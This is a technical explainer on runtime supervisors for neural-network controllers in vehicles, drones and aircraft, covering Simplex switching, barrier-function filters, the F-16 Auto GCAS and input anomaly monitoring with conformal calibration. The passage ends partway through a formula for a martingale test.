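# Runtime supervisors for learning-enabled controllers: detecting adversarial inputs and bounding reachable states

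## What a runtime supervisor is

A runtime supervisor is a separate layer of software, sometimes with its own hardware, that checks an automatic controller's commands while a machine such as a car, drone, aircraft or robot is running. It overrides those commands when it can no longer guarantee safety. Engineers use supervisors when they cannot fully verify the controller itself, most notably when it is built on neural networks. Other names for a runtime supervisor include runtime assurance, safety monitor and safety filter.

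### The control loop, and what learning changes

An automatic controller works in a loop. Sensors measure the physical system, which control engineers call the plant. The controller turns the measurements into a command, such as a steering angle or a braking force. The plant moves in response, and the loop repeats after a fixed interval called the control period. The plant's state is the set of quantities, such as position and speed, that determine how it can move next.

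An engineer writes a classical controller as equations and can often prove how the plant will behave under it. The commands of a learning-enabled controller depend instead on a trained model, usually a neural network, which may only estimate distances from camera images or may produce the steering command directly. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (Nesti, Salamini and colleagues, 2025) describes three problems with using neural networks this way. The network can give wrong outputs for inputs unlike its training data. An attacker can alter an input slightly so that the network gives a wrong output with high confidence. The software and chips that run neural networks are also optimised for average speed rather than worst-case speed, so a correct command may arrive late.

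Kalra and Paddock concluded in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report, that test-driving alone could not establish before release whether a car's controller can be trusted. If a car causes fatalities at a rate p per mile, the chance of driving n miles without one is (1 − p)ⁿ. For a rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, that chance falls to 5% at about 275 million miles, the figure that *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* gives for 95% confidence.

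Waymo's robotaxi fleet has since covered nearly that distance in commercial service. The company reports over 270 million driverless miles through June 2026, with 95% fewer crashes causing serious or fatal injuries than human drivers have. This is strong evidence about average safety on the roads where the cars drive, which Quartz (2026) describes as exclusively pre-mapped urban roads, but much weaker evidence about safety in rare situations. In November 2026 Waymo recalled all 4,488 of its vehicles because robotaxis had entered closed freeway lanes and failed to stay stopped for police hand signals, according to Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*. California had barred the cars from its freeways only days earlier, according to Sinkewicz (2026), in *Waymo issues double safety recall days after California bans robotaxis from freeways*. Developers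 also keep updating the software, and miles driven by an old version count for a new one only on the assumption that nothing important has changed.

A proof at design time has a different weakness, in that it covers only the inputs and the plant model that the engineers wrote down. Researchers can now prove properties of some neural controllers together with a model of the plant, and *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) gives an emergency-braking system as one example. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) uses the term "closed-world assumption" for the usual premise that training, test and operating data all come from the same distribution. A vehicle on an open road will eventually violate that assumption. A supervisor checks some of the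 proof's assumptions during operation.

### The parts, followed through one control period

A small vehicle might be heading straight for a wall at 10 m/s. It can brake at up to 5 m/s² and accelerate at up to 2 m/s². Its controller issues a command every 0.05 s, and its sensors give its position to within 0.5 m. A supervisor must step in while full braking can still prevent a crash, but not so early that it keeps interrupting the vehicle when there is no danger.

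A runtime supervisor can change the controller's command, which would otherwise go straight to the brakes and motor. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes the supervisor as a function that takes the current state and the proposed command and returns the command the plant will receive. The returned command must keep the plant within its safety limits and, as far as those limits allow, stay close to the proposed one.

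A control period begins when a new camera image and position reading arrive. The **input monitor** compares this data with past normal data and produces an anomaly score, a number that measures how unusual the input is. Other monitors examine the values inside the network or check that the vehicle is still in the conditions its designers specified. The learned controller uses the same image to propose a command, such as more acceleration.

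Next, the **state predictor** calculates where that command could take the vehicle. It starts from the measured position and speed, allows for the half-metre error, and applies a model of how the vehicle moves. The monitor in *Safe Controller Synthesis Using Lyapunov-based Barriers for Linear Hybrid Systems* (2026) similarly predicts the future state from a nominal model of the plant.

The **decision logic** uses the prediction and the anomaly score to decide whether to pass on the proposed command, modify it, or give control to the **fallback controller**. The fallback is deliberately simple, and here it only brakes as hard as it can. It computes its own command in every period, even when it isn't needed, so that a takeover adds no delay. The **operator display** shows which controller is active and, if the supervisor has intervened, why. The vehicle carries out the command, and the next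 round starts 0.05 s after the last one. Some checks take longer than that and have to run while the action is already under way.

Few supervisors have all of these parts. Nesti and colleagues built theirs for a balancing pendulum and a small rover, and left the detection of unfamiliar and adversarial inputs to future work. A supervisor may not need an input monitor if its sensors are trustworthy. The case for one is much stronger when a neural network estimates where the wall is, because the supervisor then relies on the kind of component it is meant to check.

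The main advantage of this arrangement is that the safety argument depends on the supervisor, the fallback and the model of the plant. Hobbs and colleagues point out that engineers therefore need not repeat the argument when they retrain or replace the main controller. They add that engineers still need some confidence in that controller, even with a supervisor. A vehicle whose fallback brakes every few seconds may be safe, but people won't want to use it.

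### Safe, recoverable and reachable

Each state of the vehicle can be plotted as a point on a chart, with its distance from the wall on the horizontal axis and its speed on the vertical axis.

The *safe set* contains the states in which no safety rule is broken. Here the only rule is not to hit the wall, so every state with some distance left is in the set. This includes states in which a crash is already unavoidable. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour, which has not hit anything yet but can no longer avoid crashing.

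The *recoverable set* leaves such cases out. It contains only the states from which the fallback controller can keep the plant in the safe set. On the chart it is the region under a curve that rises with distance, since a vehicle farther from the wall can afford to go faster. The curve belongs to the vehicle and its fallback together: weaker brakes, or a fallback that brakes less firmly, would lower it. (Readers who go on to Hobbs and colleagues should watch the vocabulary. They write "constraint set" for the safe set and "safe set" for the recoverable set.)

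The *reachable set* contains all the states the plant could occupy within a given time, called the horizon, under every allowed error and disturbance. On the chart, it is a patch around the vehicle's present state. The patch has some width from the start, because the sensors give the position only to within 0.5 m, and it spreads as the horizon grows and errors add up. Nesti and colleagues warn that computing such sets can require more memory and processing power than a real-time system has, and that the methods scale badly to plants with many state variables.

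The supervisor can let a proposed command through if the whole patch will still be inside the recoverable set when the supervisor can next intervene. If any part of the patch could leave that set before then, the fallback has to take over now, even though the vehicle may be well short of the wall and most of the patch would stay inside the set.

### Unfamiliar inputs, adversarial inputs and dangerous states

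People often run together three problems that a supervisor has to handle, partly because the worst accidents may involve all of them at once.

An **out-of-distribution input** is one unlike the data on which the controller was trained or calibrated. Hodge and colleagues give the example of a vision model trained on daytime images that has to work at night. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) stress in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* that a model can handle some unfamiliar inputs correctly and fail on some familiar ones. A camera image may also be very unfamiliar without an attacker or any danger, such as when the vehicle is standing still in the first snow of the year.

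An **adversarial input** is one that someone has altered to make the controller err. According to NIST (2025), the US standards agency, the change is often too small for a person to see, but it can also be made to physical objects, as when researchers fooled a road-sign classifier by putting black and white stickers on the signs. Dario and colleagues classify adversarial attacks as a source of errors within the training distribution, so a monitor that checks only for unfamiliar images may miss them. An attack doesn't necessarily put anyone at risk, since it may fail or the car may be parked.

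A vehicle is in a **dangerous state** when it is outside the recoverable set, whatever its inputs look like. This can happen in bright daylight, with an unaltered, ordinary and correctly interpreted image of a wall, because the controller drove too fast for too long. An input monitor would not detect the danger in that case because the inputs are normal.

So an anomaly score alone does not show whether the vehicle has room to stop or must brake. But the two kinds of check depend on each other. The state predictor assumes an error bound, which is the largest difference it allows between the measured state and the true one (0.5 m in the example). If an unfamiliar or adversarial image shifts the position estimate by three metres, the predicted patch is in the wrong place, and the vehicle may be unsafe even if every later step of the calculation is correct.

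An attacker may also target the supervisor's own measurements. *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* (2026), which deals with learned control of radio networks, examines whether a supervisor can still tell when to switch if someone falsifies them. Earlier work had modelled monitors that make random errors at known rates. According to the paper, no known work had addressed deliberate corruption of the monitor's inputs in this architecture.

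### From factory upgrades to foundation models

The design goes back to work on a different problem, which was that factories and armed forces in the 1990s were running outdated control software because they were afraid to change it. Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi (1995), in *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems*, explained why the standard safeguard, having several computers vote on each output, did not help. Upgrading a minority of the computers had no effect because the others outvoted them, while upgrading a majority meant that a bug in the new version would make the system fail.

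Their alternative, the Simplex architecture, dropped the requirement that the controllers agree. A new controller could issue any command as long as the plant stayed within stated limits, and a trusted controller took over if the plant did not. They demonstrated this with a personal computer that balanced an inverted pendulum, inviting audience members to rewrite the control software while it ran and even to introduce bugs. By their account, the changes could improve the balancing but could not make it worse. *The simplex architecture for safe on-line control system upgrades* (Seto, Krogh and colleagues, 1998) applied the idea to a machine for making semiconductors. In 2001 Sha stated the idea more generally, and Crenshaw (2008) summarizes the result as a way of combining two algorithms to get the safety of one and the features of the other.

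The untrusted controller can also be a human pilot. The US Air Force's F-16s carry a supervisor, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, that takes control when it predicts the aircraft will hit the ground. Hobbs and colleagues describe a May 2016 flight in which a student pilot passed out in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity, and the aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The system rolled the wings level and pulled up less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

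A neural network can fill the same role, and later versions adapt the design to neural networks. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) describes Neural Simplex, in which the safe controller passes some information back to the learned one to reduce needless takeovers. The paper extends that cooperation to perception, the stage that turns sensor data into a description of the surroundings.

The most ambitious recent proposal, published by Zheng and colleagues in October 2026, is for vehicles and robots that use foundation models, the large general-purpose networks behind today's chatbots and image-understanding systems. They think that proving such a model correct is a remote goal, and that for many open-ended tasks it is hard even to state what correct means. They propose to separate capability from authority. The model may interpret scenes and suggest plans, but a Simplex-style supervisor controls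 whether its suggestions reach the motors. The supervisor can block or modify a single action, or hand over to a verified fallback such as emergency braking or, for a drone, a safe hover.

The supervisor uses work done at design time. The architecture gives it an explicit description of the scene, with objects, positions and uncertainties that it can check. Formal verification provides the conditions that must continue to hold. Testing shows where the system fails in practice and helps set the thresholds for intervention, though it provides only evidence for a threshold and can't guarantee it. Operators need to see why an intervention happened, which assumption failed and whether the fallback now has control.

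This is a research agenda, arranged in a cautious order. It begins with tasks whose results a separate program can check, followed by methods for combining evidence about single parts into a claim about a whole vehicle, and then certification of complete systems in operation. Direct verification of the foundation models comes last, starting with small ones. The hardest problem on the list may be incomplete perception, which the original Simplex did not have to handle because Sha and colleagues assumed that the state of the plant was observable. In an example from Zheng and colleagues, the perception system leaves a pedestrian out of its description of the scene, and the supervisor can then approve a command that hits the pedestrian even though the supervisor's reasoning is correct.

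## Setting the safety limits and the fallback

An engineer building a supervisor first turns each hazard into a condition on the plant's state that a computer can check. For the vehicle heading towards the wall, the condition is that the distance to the wall stays above zero. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of two aircraft in formation that must never come within 30 metres of each other, so their separation minus 30 must never be negative. The safe set consists of the states that meet all such conditions. The supervisor does not protect against hazards the engineer leaves out. For example, if the only condition is that the vehicle must not hit the wall, the supervisor will allow it to stop abruptly in a traffic lane.

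The next choice is the fallback, which in the example brakes as hard as it can. Stopping from speed v at a constant deceleration b takes v²/(2b) metres. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) uses the same formula to define the recoverable set of a small rover. At 10 m/s, a vehicle that can brake at 5 m/s² needs 10 m to stop. At 5 m from the wall it would still be in the safe set, but even with full braking it would hit the wall at about 7 m/s. The supervisor therefore has to act at the edge of the recoverable set, while the fallback can still prevent the crash.

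### The stopping rule

In practice it has to act slightly earlier still, because each approval gives the learned controller a period of freedom. Suppose the supervisor approves a command for τ seconds and the controller spends all of that time accelerating at its maximum rate a. The vehicle covers vτ + ½aτ² metres and reaches a speed of v + aτ. The fallback then needs (v + aτ)²/(2b) metres to stop. The wall may also be closer than the sensors indicate, by up to the error bound e. So the measured distance must be at least

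vτ + ½aτ² + (v + aτ)²/(2b) + e

With v = 10 m/s, τ = 0.05 s, a = 2 m/s², b = 5 m/s² and e = 0.5 m, the terms are 0.5, 0.0025, 10.201 and 0.5 m, and sum to about 11.2 m. Of this, 10 m is the braking distance from 10 m/s, 0.7 m allows for one more control period before braking starts, and 0.5 m covers the sensor error.

The required distance depends much more on the brakes than on the computer. On a wet road that limits braking to 2.5 m/s², it rises to 21.4 m, so estimating the road surface well matters more than shortening the control period. Brakes that take 0.2 s to respond add 2 m on a dry road. The rule also assumes that the speed reading is exact. A reading 0.5 m/s too low would require about 1.1 m more, which is twice the allowance for position.

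Hobbs and colleagues derive the same kind of curve for a car that can accelerate away from a wall at one unit. Its highest safe speed is the square root of twice its distance from the wall. They also show that, in a straight line, no controller can recover from more states than full braking can. Engineers call this largest recoverable set the viability kernel.

Few plants allow such a simple formula. Engineers can compute a recoverable set in advance, but for a complex plant the result may leave out much of the true set. They can instead simulate the fallback from the present state in every period and check that it reaches a state where the plant can safely remain, such as a standstill. This method doesn't require computing the whole set, and it copes better with a changing environment. Hobbs and colleagues caution that the forecast may become more sensitive to noise as the recovery manoeuvre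 gets longer.

### Switching, trimming or following a stored plan

A Simplex supervisor leaves the learned controller's commands unchanged until the vehicle fails the stopping rule, then immediately switches fully to the fallback. The supervisor needs a fallback that engineers have verified, a recoverable set for that fallback, and a prediction one control period ahead. Phan and colleagues list several ways to make that prediction. The crudest method shrinks the recoverable set by the most the state could change in one period and switches whenever the plant leaves the smaller set, whatever the command. A more precise method computes where the current command could lead. In the example, a command to coast needs only 11.0 m, so a supervisor that accounts for the command can wait a little longer before switching.

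Simplex loses performance mostly because its recoverable sets are too small. If engineers can prove recovery from only half of the recoverable states, the fallback will take over unnecessarily in the other half.

A *control barrier function* filter leaves the learned controller in charge and changes its command as little as possible. It uses a function h of the state that is zero at the edge of the recoverable set and positive inside it. For the vehicle, h is the measured distance minus the half-metre error minus v²/(2b). The filter accepts only commands for which

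dh/dt ≥ −αh

where α is a positive number that the engineer chooses (the general theory allows any suitable increasing function of h in place of αh). The margin may shrink quickly while it is large, more slowly as it runs out, and not at all once it reaches zero. For h to qualify as a control barrier function, some available command must satisfy this condition everywhere in the set. In each control period, the filter solves a small optimisation problem:

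minimise (u − u_proposed)² over u, subject to dh/dt ≥ −αh and −5 ≤ u ≤ 2

Here u is the acceleration that the vehicle receives. For the vehicle, dh/dt is −v(1 + u/b), so the condition reduces to u ≤ b(αh/v − 1), and full braking always satisfies it. If the engineer had used the distance to the wall as h, dh/dt would be −v, which does not depend on u, so the filter would have nothing to adjust. A filter built on the safe set fails for the same reason as a supervisor that waits until the vehicle reaches the edge of that set.

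The choice of α makes a large difference. In the table, the vehicle is travelling at 10 m/s and the learned controller commands full acceleration, 2 m/s². Negative numbers mean braking.

| Measured distance | Simplex switch | Filter, α = 2 per second | Filter, α = 20 per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 m | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 15 m | 2 | −0.5 | 2 |
| 13 m | 2 | −2.5 | 2 |
| 11.1 m | −5 | −4.4 | 1 |
| 10.5 m | −5 | −5 | −5 |

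With α = 20, which is one divided by the control period, the filter starts to intervene at 11.2 m, just where the Simplex rule does, but at first it only trims the acceleration. With α = 2 it starts at 17.5 m and slows the vehicle gently. Its change to the command is the smallest that the condition allows at each moment, but it interferes with many commands that a Simplex supervisor would let through. (The condition treats time as continuous, while the vehicle holds each command for 0.05 s, so a real design needs a little extra margin.)

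This may explain why specialists describe these filters so differently. Hobbs and colleagues credit them with changing the command smoothly. In *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), who favour Simplex, warn of chattering, in which small fluctuations near the edge turn the constraint on and off and wear out the actuators. In the example at 10 m/s, a 10 cm jitter in the distance reading changes the permitted acceleration by 1 m/s² when α is 20, but by only 0.1 m/s² when α is 2. A designer has to give up some smoothness to get later intervention.

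Jäger and colleagues raise two other objections that are harder to fix by tuning. Finding a valid barrier function for a nonlinear plant with limited actuators remains an open problem. The optimisation can also fail, either because conflicting constraints leave no acceptable command or because the solver runs out of time. For plants whose motion depends linearly on the command, the optimisation is a quadratic program, which computers solve quickly and reliably, but for other plants the worst-case solving time is hard to bound. A supervisor that depends on a filter therefore still needs a fallback for when the filter returns no command.

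*The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) introduces Black-Box Simplex, which always has a fallback because it stores a plan in advance. The learned controller proposes a single command. A second controller, which need not be verified, extends this command into a complete plan that ends in a safe state. For the vehicle, the plan might be to accelerate for one period and then brake to a stop over 41 periods. A trusted checker tests the plan against a model of the plant. If the plan passes, it replaces the stored one and the vehicle carries out its first command. If the plan fails, or the check does not finish in time, the vehicle carries out the next command from the stored plan.

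Mehmood and colleagues prove safety by induction. If the vehicle starts with a plan that is safe forever, and the checker only replaces it with another plan that is safe forever, then the vehicle always has such a plan, however badly both controllers behave. A second theorem, on performance, shows that the learned controller keeps full control if its commands are always recoverable, the second controller finds a safe plan whenever one exists, and the checker accepts every safe plan. These conditions are demanding, and a real system will sometimes fail to meet them and override a harmless command.

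In simulations, neural networks steered groups of F-16s across a circle. Two aircraft collided when the networks flew alone. With the checker in place, 15 aircraft crossed while staying 1,500 feet apart, and the stored plans produced a roundabout-like manoeuvre that nobody had programmed. The checker needs computation at runtime and depends completely on the plant model. If the brakes are weaker than the model assumes, the checker will approve plans in which the vehicle hits the wall. When disturbances are possible, the checker has to compute reachable sets online, which takes much more computation than a single simulation.

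Engineers have also tried blending, in which the vehicle follows a weighted average of the two controllers' commands and the fallback's weight grows as danger approaches. This avoids sudden jumps, but the average of two safe commands may be unsafe. If the learned controller steers left around an obstacle and the fallback steers right, the average can send the vehicle straight ahead. Jäger and colleagues note that the two commands can cancel each other out in this way, which makes blended controllers hard to certify.

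### Handing control back

In the traditional Simplex design, as Phan and colleagues describe it, the fallback keeps control permanently once it takes over. That is acceptable for a laboratory test but not for a delivery robot that has to finish a job. The obvious remedy is to return control to the learned controller as soon as the vehicle passes the stopping rule again, which Hobbs and colleagues call an unlatched design.

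The supervisor can switch the brakes on and off rapidly. Suppose the fallback takes over at a measured distance of 11.20 m, just short of what the rule requires. After one period of full braking, the vehicle is travelling at 9.75 m/s with 10.71 m left, and the rule now requires only 10.69 m, so the learned controller regains control. If it accelerates again, the next check fails, and the brakes have gone on, off and on again within a tenth of a second. This doesn't bring the vehicle closer to a crash, since every step obeyed the rule, but passengers would find it very unpleasant.

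Designers usually prevent rapid switching with *hysteresis*, which means setting a stricter condition for returning control to the learned controller than for taking it away. The supervisor might require enough room for five periods of full acceleration instead of one. In the example, it would then keep braking until the vehicle had slowed to about 1.75 m/s. A *dwell time*, a minimum time between switches, also prevents rapid switching. Designers must apply it only to the handover back to the learned controller, because delaying the fallback could compromise safety.

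Phan and colleagues offer a more selective test, in which the supervisor simulates the learned controller for some time ahead and returns control only if this would not trigger another takeover. A controller that is about to steer away from a wall regains control sooner than one that is about to accelerate into it. They also tried the simpler method of waiting until the plant is far enough from the switching boundary, and found that neither method was very sensitive to the exact settings. The choice between them affects comfort and speed but not safety, provided that the supervisor never returns control in a state where it would have to take over again immediately.

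Their Neural Simplex Architecture also tries to correct the mistake that caused the takeover. While the fallback is in control, the neural network keeps proposing commands, which are not carried out. A simulator predicts the state each command would have led to, and a training algorithm penalises commands that would have taken the system outside the recoverable set. The network can then resume control with less chance of repeating its error.

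In a 2019 experiment on balancing a simulated pendulum, Phan and colleagues compared two ways of training a controller under a supervisor. Some controllers learned from the fallback's action in place of each unrecoverable one, and others learned from the unrecoverable actions themselves, with a large penalty attached. After a million training steps, every controller was tested from the same 1,000 random starting positions. Those trained on the fallback's actions made at least one unrecoverable move in every run, while those trained with penalties made none. The likely reason is that a controller whose unrecoverable actions are always replaced gets no training signal that they were bad. A pendulum is a simple plant, and penalties based on a simulator's predictions are only as accurate as the simulator. But the safety guarantee doesn't depend on the retraining, because the supervisor checks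 the new network just as it checked the old one.

### Larger recoverable sets and more than one fallback

A proof that has to cover every situation at once gives a small recoverable set. Jäger and colleagues address this in work published in October 2026 on a wheeled robot that follows a path. How well the robot can recover from a sideways error depends partly on how sharply the path bends, so a set that holds for every bend is needlessly small on a straight stretch. The researchers divide the possible conditions into ranges and do the heavy analysis at design time. For each range, they first prove that the fallback brings the robot back to the path from a small core of states, then use reachability analysis to add states from which it is certain to reach that core. At runtime, the supervisor assembles the recoverable set for the current situation from these results, without proving anything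 new.

Jäger and colleagues also give the supervisor several fallbacks, since one may recover from states that another cannot, or recover faster. However, repeatedly switching among them can make a plant unstable even when each controller alone would stabilise it. One standard way to prevent this is to keep each fallback in control long enough for the disturbance from the last switch to die down. An earlier layered design for a drone had several fallbacks but no proof that covered the switches. Jäger and colleagues work out timing limits for the switches as part of the design-time analysis.

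They tested the system in two simulators and on a physical robot, where it supervised a network trained to imitate demonstrations. They report that the system stayed safe when they injected faults. The decision took 0.028 milliseconds on average and 4.13 milliseconds at worst, less than a tenth of the control period. This is good evidence that the larger sets needn't take much computing time. But the robot's error has only two state variables, and the design-time analysis will be much harder for a plant with a dozen.

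### Auto GCAS, a fallback with one manoeuvre

The F-16's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) shows how much a very simple fallback can do. According to Thuloweit's *Testers at Edwards meet with Auto GCAS survivor*, the system continuously predicts the aircraft's path and compares it with a terrain profile built from onboard elevation data. The instant the predicted path touches the profile, the autopilot abruptly rolls the aircraft upright and pulls up at about 5 g until the aircraft is sure to clear the terrain. It then returns control to the pilot.

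The system has no fixed trigger height, for the same reason that the vehicle has no fixed braking point. By a rough calculation, an aircraft diving at 45 degrees and 600 miles per hour loses about 540 metres before it levels out, if the pull-up follows a circular arc with a net upward acceleration of 4 g. It loses another 190 metres for every second it first spends rolling upright. At half the speed, the pull-up would lose a quarter as much height. Popular Science's *How software saved a stealth fighter jet* describes an F-22 that was upside down, nose low and flying at about 600 miles per hour when the system took over at 13,520 feet above sea level. When the recovery ended, the aircraft was about 2,600 feet above the ground.

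A single manoeuvre gives a smaller recoverable set than a skilled pilot has, since a pilot can sometimes turn away from a ridge too high to climb over, but it left engineers with only one manoeuvre to test. Shapiro, in *Point of Recovery*, reports 1,670 automatic pull-ups over 103 flights without a failure. If those trials were independent and typical of real use, they would rule out a failure rate above about 0.18% with 95% confidence.

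Shapiro also ranks the system's requirements. It must first do no harm, then not interfere, and then prevent collisions. Preventing collisions comes last because fighter pilots fly low and close together on purpose, and an unnecessary 5 g pull-up could itself be dangerous. A system that often interfered would also lose the pilots' trust. Auto GCAS therefore waits until the last moment, and the pilot can override it.

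The Air Force's own most recent dated count appears to be from November 2022. Cremedas (2022), in *Software Saves Lives*, reports that the system had saved 11 F-16s since 2014, and quotes the Air Force's chief of aviation safety as saying that 15 people were alive because of it. The Air Force Safety Center also counted three F-22s, but the manufacturer, Lockheed Martin, considered only one of them a definite save. Such disagreements are hard to avoid because counting a save means judging what would have happened without the system. In the May 2016 case, for example, the student pilot regained consciousness during the recovery and started pulling up himself.

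Lockheed Martin credits Auto GCAS with saving 13 pilots and 12 F-16s. The head of its Israeli division repeated those numbers when she announced that Israel's F-16s would get the system, according to NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026). The same numbers appear on an undated company page, Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*, so they may not be a new count. Even the lower count is impressive compared with what the Air Force expected. Shapiro reports a forecast of 10 lives and upwards of 14 aircraft saved over the remaining life of the F-16 fleet, and the system had nearly reached the aircraft figure within about eight years.

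The Navy and Marine Corps have followed with a version for older F/A-18s. *Test Squadrons Prove ATAWS Ready for Legacy Hornet Pilots*, a Navy press release in Seapower, explains that these aircraft have manual throttles, so the system can level the wings and pull up but cannot change engine power. Two fallbacks that perform the same manoeuvre can therefore have different recoverable sets if one controls less of the aircraft. The test squadrons flew 16 of their 64 flights to check that the system would not trigger unnecessarily. The Navy is about to install Auto GCAS on its newer Super Hornets and Growlers, according to a September 2026 article in Aviation Week.

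### When the plant cannot simply stop

The Auto GCAS manoeuvre ends in a climb, which no aircraft can sustain indefinitely, but it gives the pilot time to regain consciousness or their bearings. The running example is easier because the vehicle can stay where it is once it has stopped short of the wall. Many plants have no state in which they can safely remain, so their designers must also specify how the fallback ends.

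Mehmood and colleagues suggest that a swarm of fixed-wing aircraft in trouble could fly in circles that do not cross, to give people time to intervene. This is safe forever only in a model that leaves out fuel. Hobbs and colleagues include fuel in their example of a spacecraft that must keep its distance from another. Their fallback steers it onto an ellipse around the other craft that it can follow without firing its thrusters, so waiting uses no fuel. A tiny disturbance can still push it off the ellipse, so they recommend either a controller that draws it back or a wider region around the orbit that it cannot leave. When engineers can't find any state that is safe indefinitely, they can still guarantee safety for a limited time, which is useful if help will arrive within that time.

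Stopping can also be dangerous for plants that are able to stop. A car that brakes to a halt in a fast lane to avoid an obstacle becomes an obstacle to the traffic behind it. Mehmood and colleagues propose that a car should steer to the side of the road before it stops, and that a drone should fly to the nearest emergency landing place. Both outcomes are better, but the fallback needs more information to reach them. To pull over, it has to know where the edge of the road is and whether another car is in the way, and it may have to get that information from the same cameras and neural networks that led the supervisor to intervene. Full braking doesn't need this information, so an engineer may want to keep it as a second fallback for when the cameras can't be trusted.

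## Detecting inputs unlike the training data

A supervisor that applies full braking when the cameras can't be trusted needs an input monitor to detect when that happens. To build one, an engineer chooses a signal to monitor, turns it into an anomaly score and sets a threshold using past normal data. Finally, the engineer combines scores over time so that a single odd frame doesn't stop the vehicle.

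### Choosing what to monitor

The most direct signal is the raw input, such as the camera image. A monitor that uses it needs no access to the controller's network, which may belong to another company. But images vary in many ways that don't affect driving, and a monitor that compares whole images may react as strongly to a new billboard as to a fogged lens.

Internal activations, the numbers a network computes between its input and its output, leave out some of the image's irrelevant detail. Reading them takes almost no extra computation, since the controller produces them anyway. But the network may already have lost whatever made the image unusual. If it never learned to register a fallen cyclist, the activations may look like those for an empty road.

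Engineers can also compare several outputs for the same input, either from separately trained networks or from one network with some randomness built in, and treat a wide spread as a sign of trouble. However, networks trained on the same data may all make the same mistake, and computing the extra outputs takes time. Another option is to check whether the controller's actions are consistent. Many robot controllers plan a short sequence of movements and replan before finishing it, so successive plans overlap. If one plan is to brake and the next, a moment later, is to accelerate, something is probably wrong.

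*SAFE* (2025) compares such signals on vision-language-action models, large networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. The measure is ROC-AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen failed run gets a higher score than a randomly chosen successful one, so guessing gives 50%. On tasks that the detectors had not seen before, the model's confidence in its own outputs gave only 54–62%. Disagreement among ten sampled actions gave 62–71%, and sampling them took 1.5 to 2.2 times as long as generating one. The best distance-based score on internal activations reached 74%, and a small network trained to read those activations reached 78%. (Some methods don't work with every model, so these averages are only roughly comparable.)

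### From a score to a threshold

A simple anomaly score is the average distance from a new input to its nearest neighbours in the training data, but the monitor then has to store that data and search it in every control period. Cai and Koutsoukos (2020), in *Real-time Out-of-distribution Detection in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems*, avoided this by training networks to produce the score. One of their networks, an autoencoder, compresses an image and reconstructs it, and the score is the reconstruction error. The other maps normal images close to a single point, and the score is the squared distance from that point.

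A score of 4.6 means nothing until the engineer knows what normal images score. *Split conformal calibration* answers this by dividing the normal data in two. One part trains the scoring method, and the other, the calibration set, gives n scores for comparison. For a new input with score s, the monitor computes

p = (1 + number of calibration scores ≥ s) / (n + 1)

and raises an alarm if p is no larger than a chosen rate ε.

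Suppose the vehicle's engineer has 19 calibration images, the highest scores among them are 5.1, 4.2 and 3.9, and ε is 10%. A new image that scores 4.6 has one calibration score above it, so p is 2/20, or 10%, and the monitor raises an alarm. An image that scores 4.0 has two above it, so p is 15% and the monitor raises no alarm. If the new image is normal, it is equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the ranking, so its chance of being in the top two is exactly 10% (ignoring ties). This holds for any scoring method, but the guarantee limits only false alarms, so a bad method will still miss most of the unfamiliar images.

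Cai and Koutsoukos leave out the two 1s in the formula. This hardly matters with their 2,040 calibration images, but it would matter a lot with 19, because a normal image would score higher than all of them one time in 20 and get a p of zero. With the 1s included, p can't fall below 1/(n + 1), so an engineer who wants a false-alarm rate of 0.1% per check needs at least 999 calibration images.

The argument depends on *exchangeability*, which means that every ordering of the calibration inputs and the new one is equally probable. Consecutive video frames are not exchangeable. At 20 frames a second, the vehicle moves only half a metre between frames, so a strange shadow usually appears in consecutive frames and false alarms come in bursts. For the same reason, 2,000 frames from ten drives contain much less information than 2,000 unrelated images. If all ten drives took place in sunshine, every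 frame may exceed the threshold on the first cloudy day.

One solution is to calibrate on whole runs. The engineer takes the highest score from each normal run and sets the threshold so that at most, say, 10% of new normal runs will ever cross it. It doesn't matter how similar the frames within a run are, because only the runs have to be exchangeable. Most detectors for robot arms use a refinement called functional conformal prediction, in which the threshold changes as the task proceeds. The disadvantage of calibrating on whole runs is that a run with hundreds of frames counts as only one example.

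### Why a low false-alarm rate is not low enough

A monitor that checks 20 frames a second makes 72,000 checks an hour, so a false-alarm rate of 0.1% per check produces about 72 false alarms an hour. If each one triggered the fallback, the vehicle would brake unnecessarily more than once a minute. Raising the threshold enough to allow only one false alarm an hour would make the monitor miss many unfamiliar images.

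Temporal filtering is usually better. If the monitor acts only after two alarms in a row, and false alarms are independent, the false-alarm rate falls to 72,000 × 0.001² = 0.072 per hour, or about one every 14 hours. The filter adds a delay of one control period, during which the vehicle travels half a metre.

Consecutive real frames are correlated, so the filter can help far less. Suppose each false alarm has a 90% chance of being followed by another. The 72 alarms an hour then come in about seven bursts, and a filter that waits for three alarms in a row still lets nearly six bursts through. To get below one an hour, it has to wait for 20 in a row, which adds 0.95 s of delay. At 10 m/s, the vehicle travels 9.5 m in that time, nearly its stopping distance.

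Waiting for an unbroken run also wastes evidence. A detector that flags unfamiliar frames 80% of the time, independently, has only about a 1% chance of flagging any given 20 in a row. It also makes no distinction between a frame that barely crosses the threshold and one that is wildly abnormal. A *martingale test* uses the p-values themselves. It starts from 1 and multiplies by a factor for every new frame:

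M = κp₁^(κ−1) × κp₂^(κ−1) × … , with κ between 0 and 1

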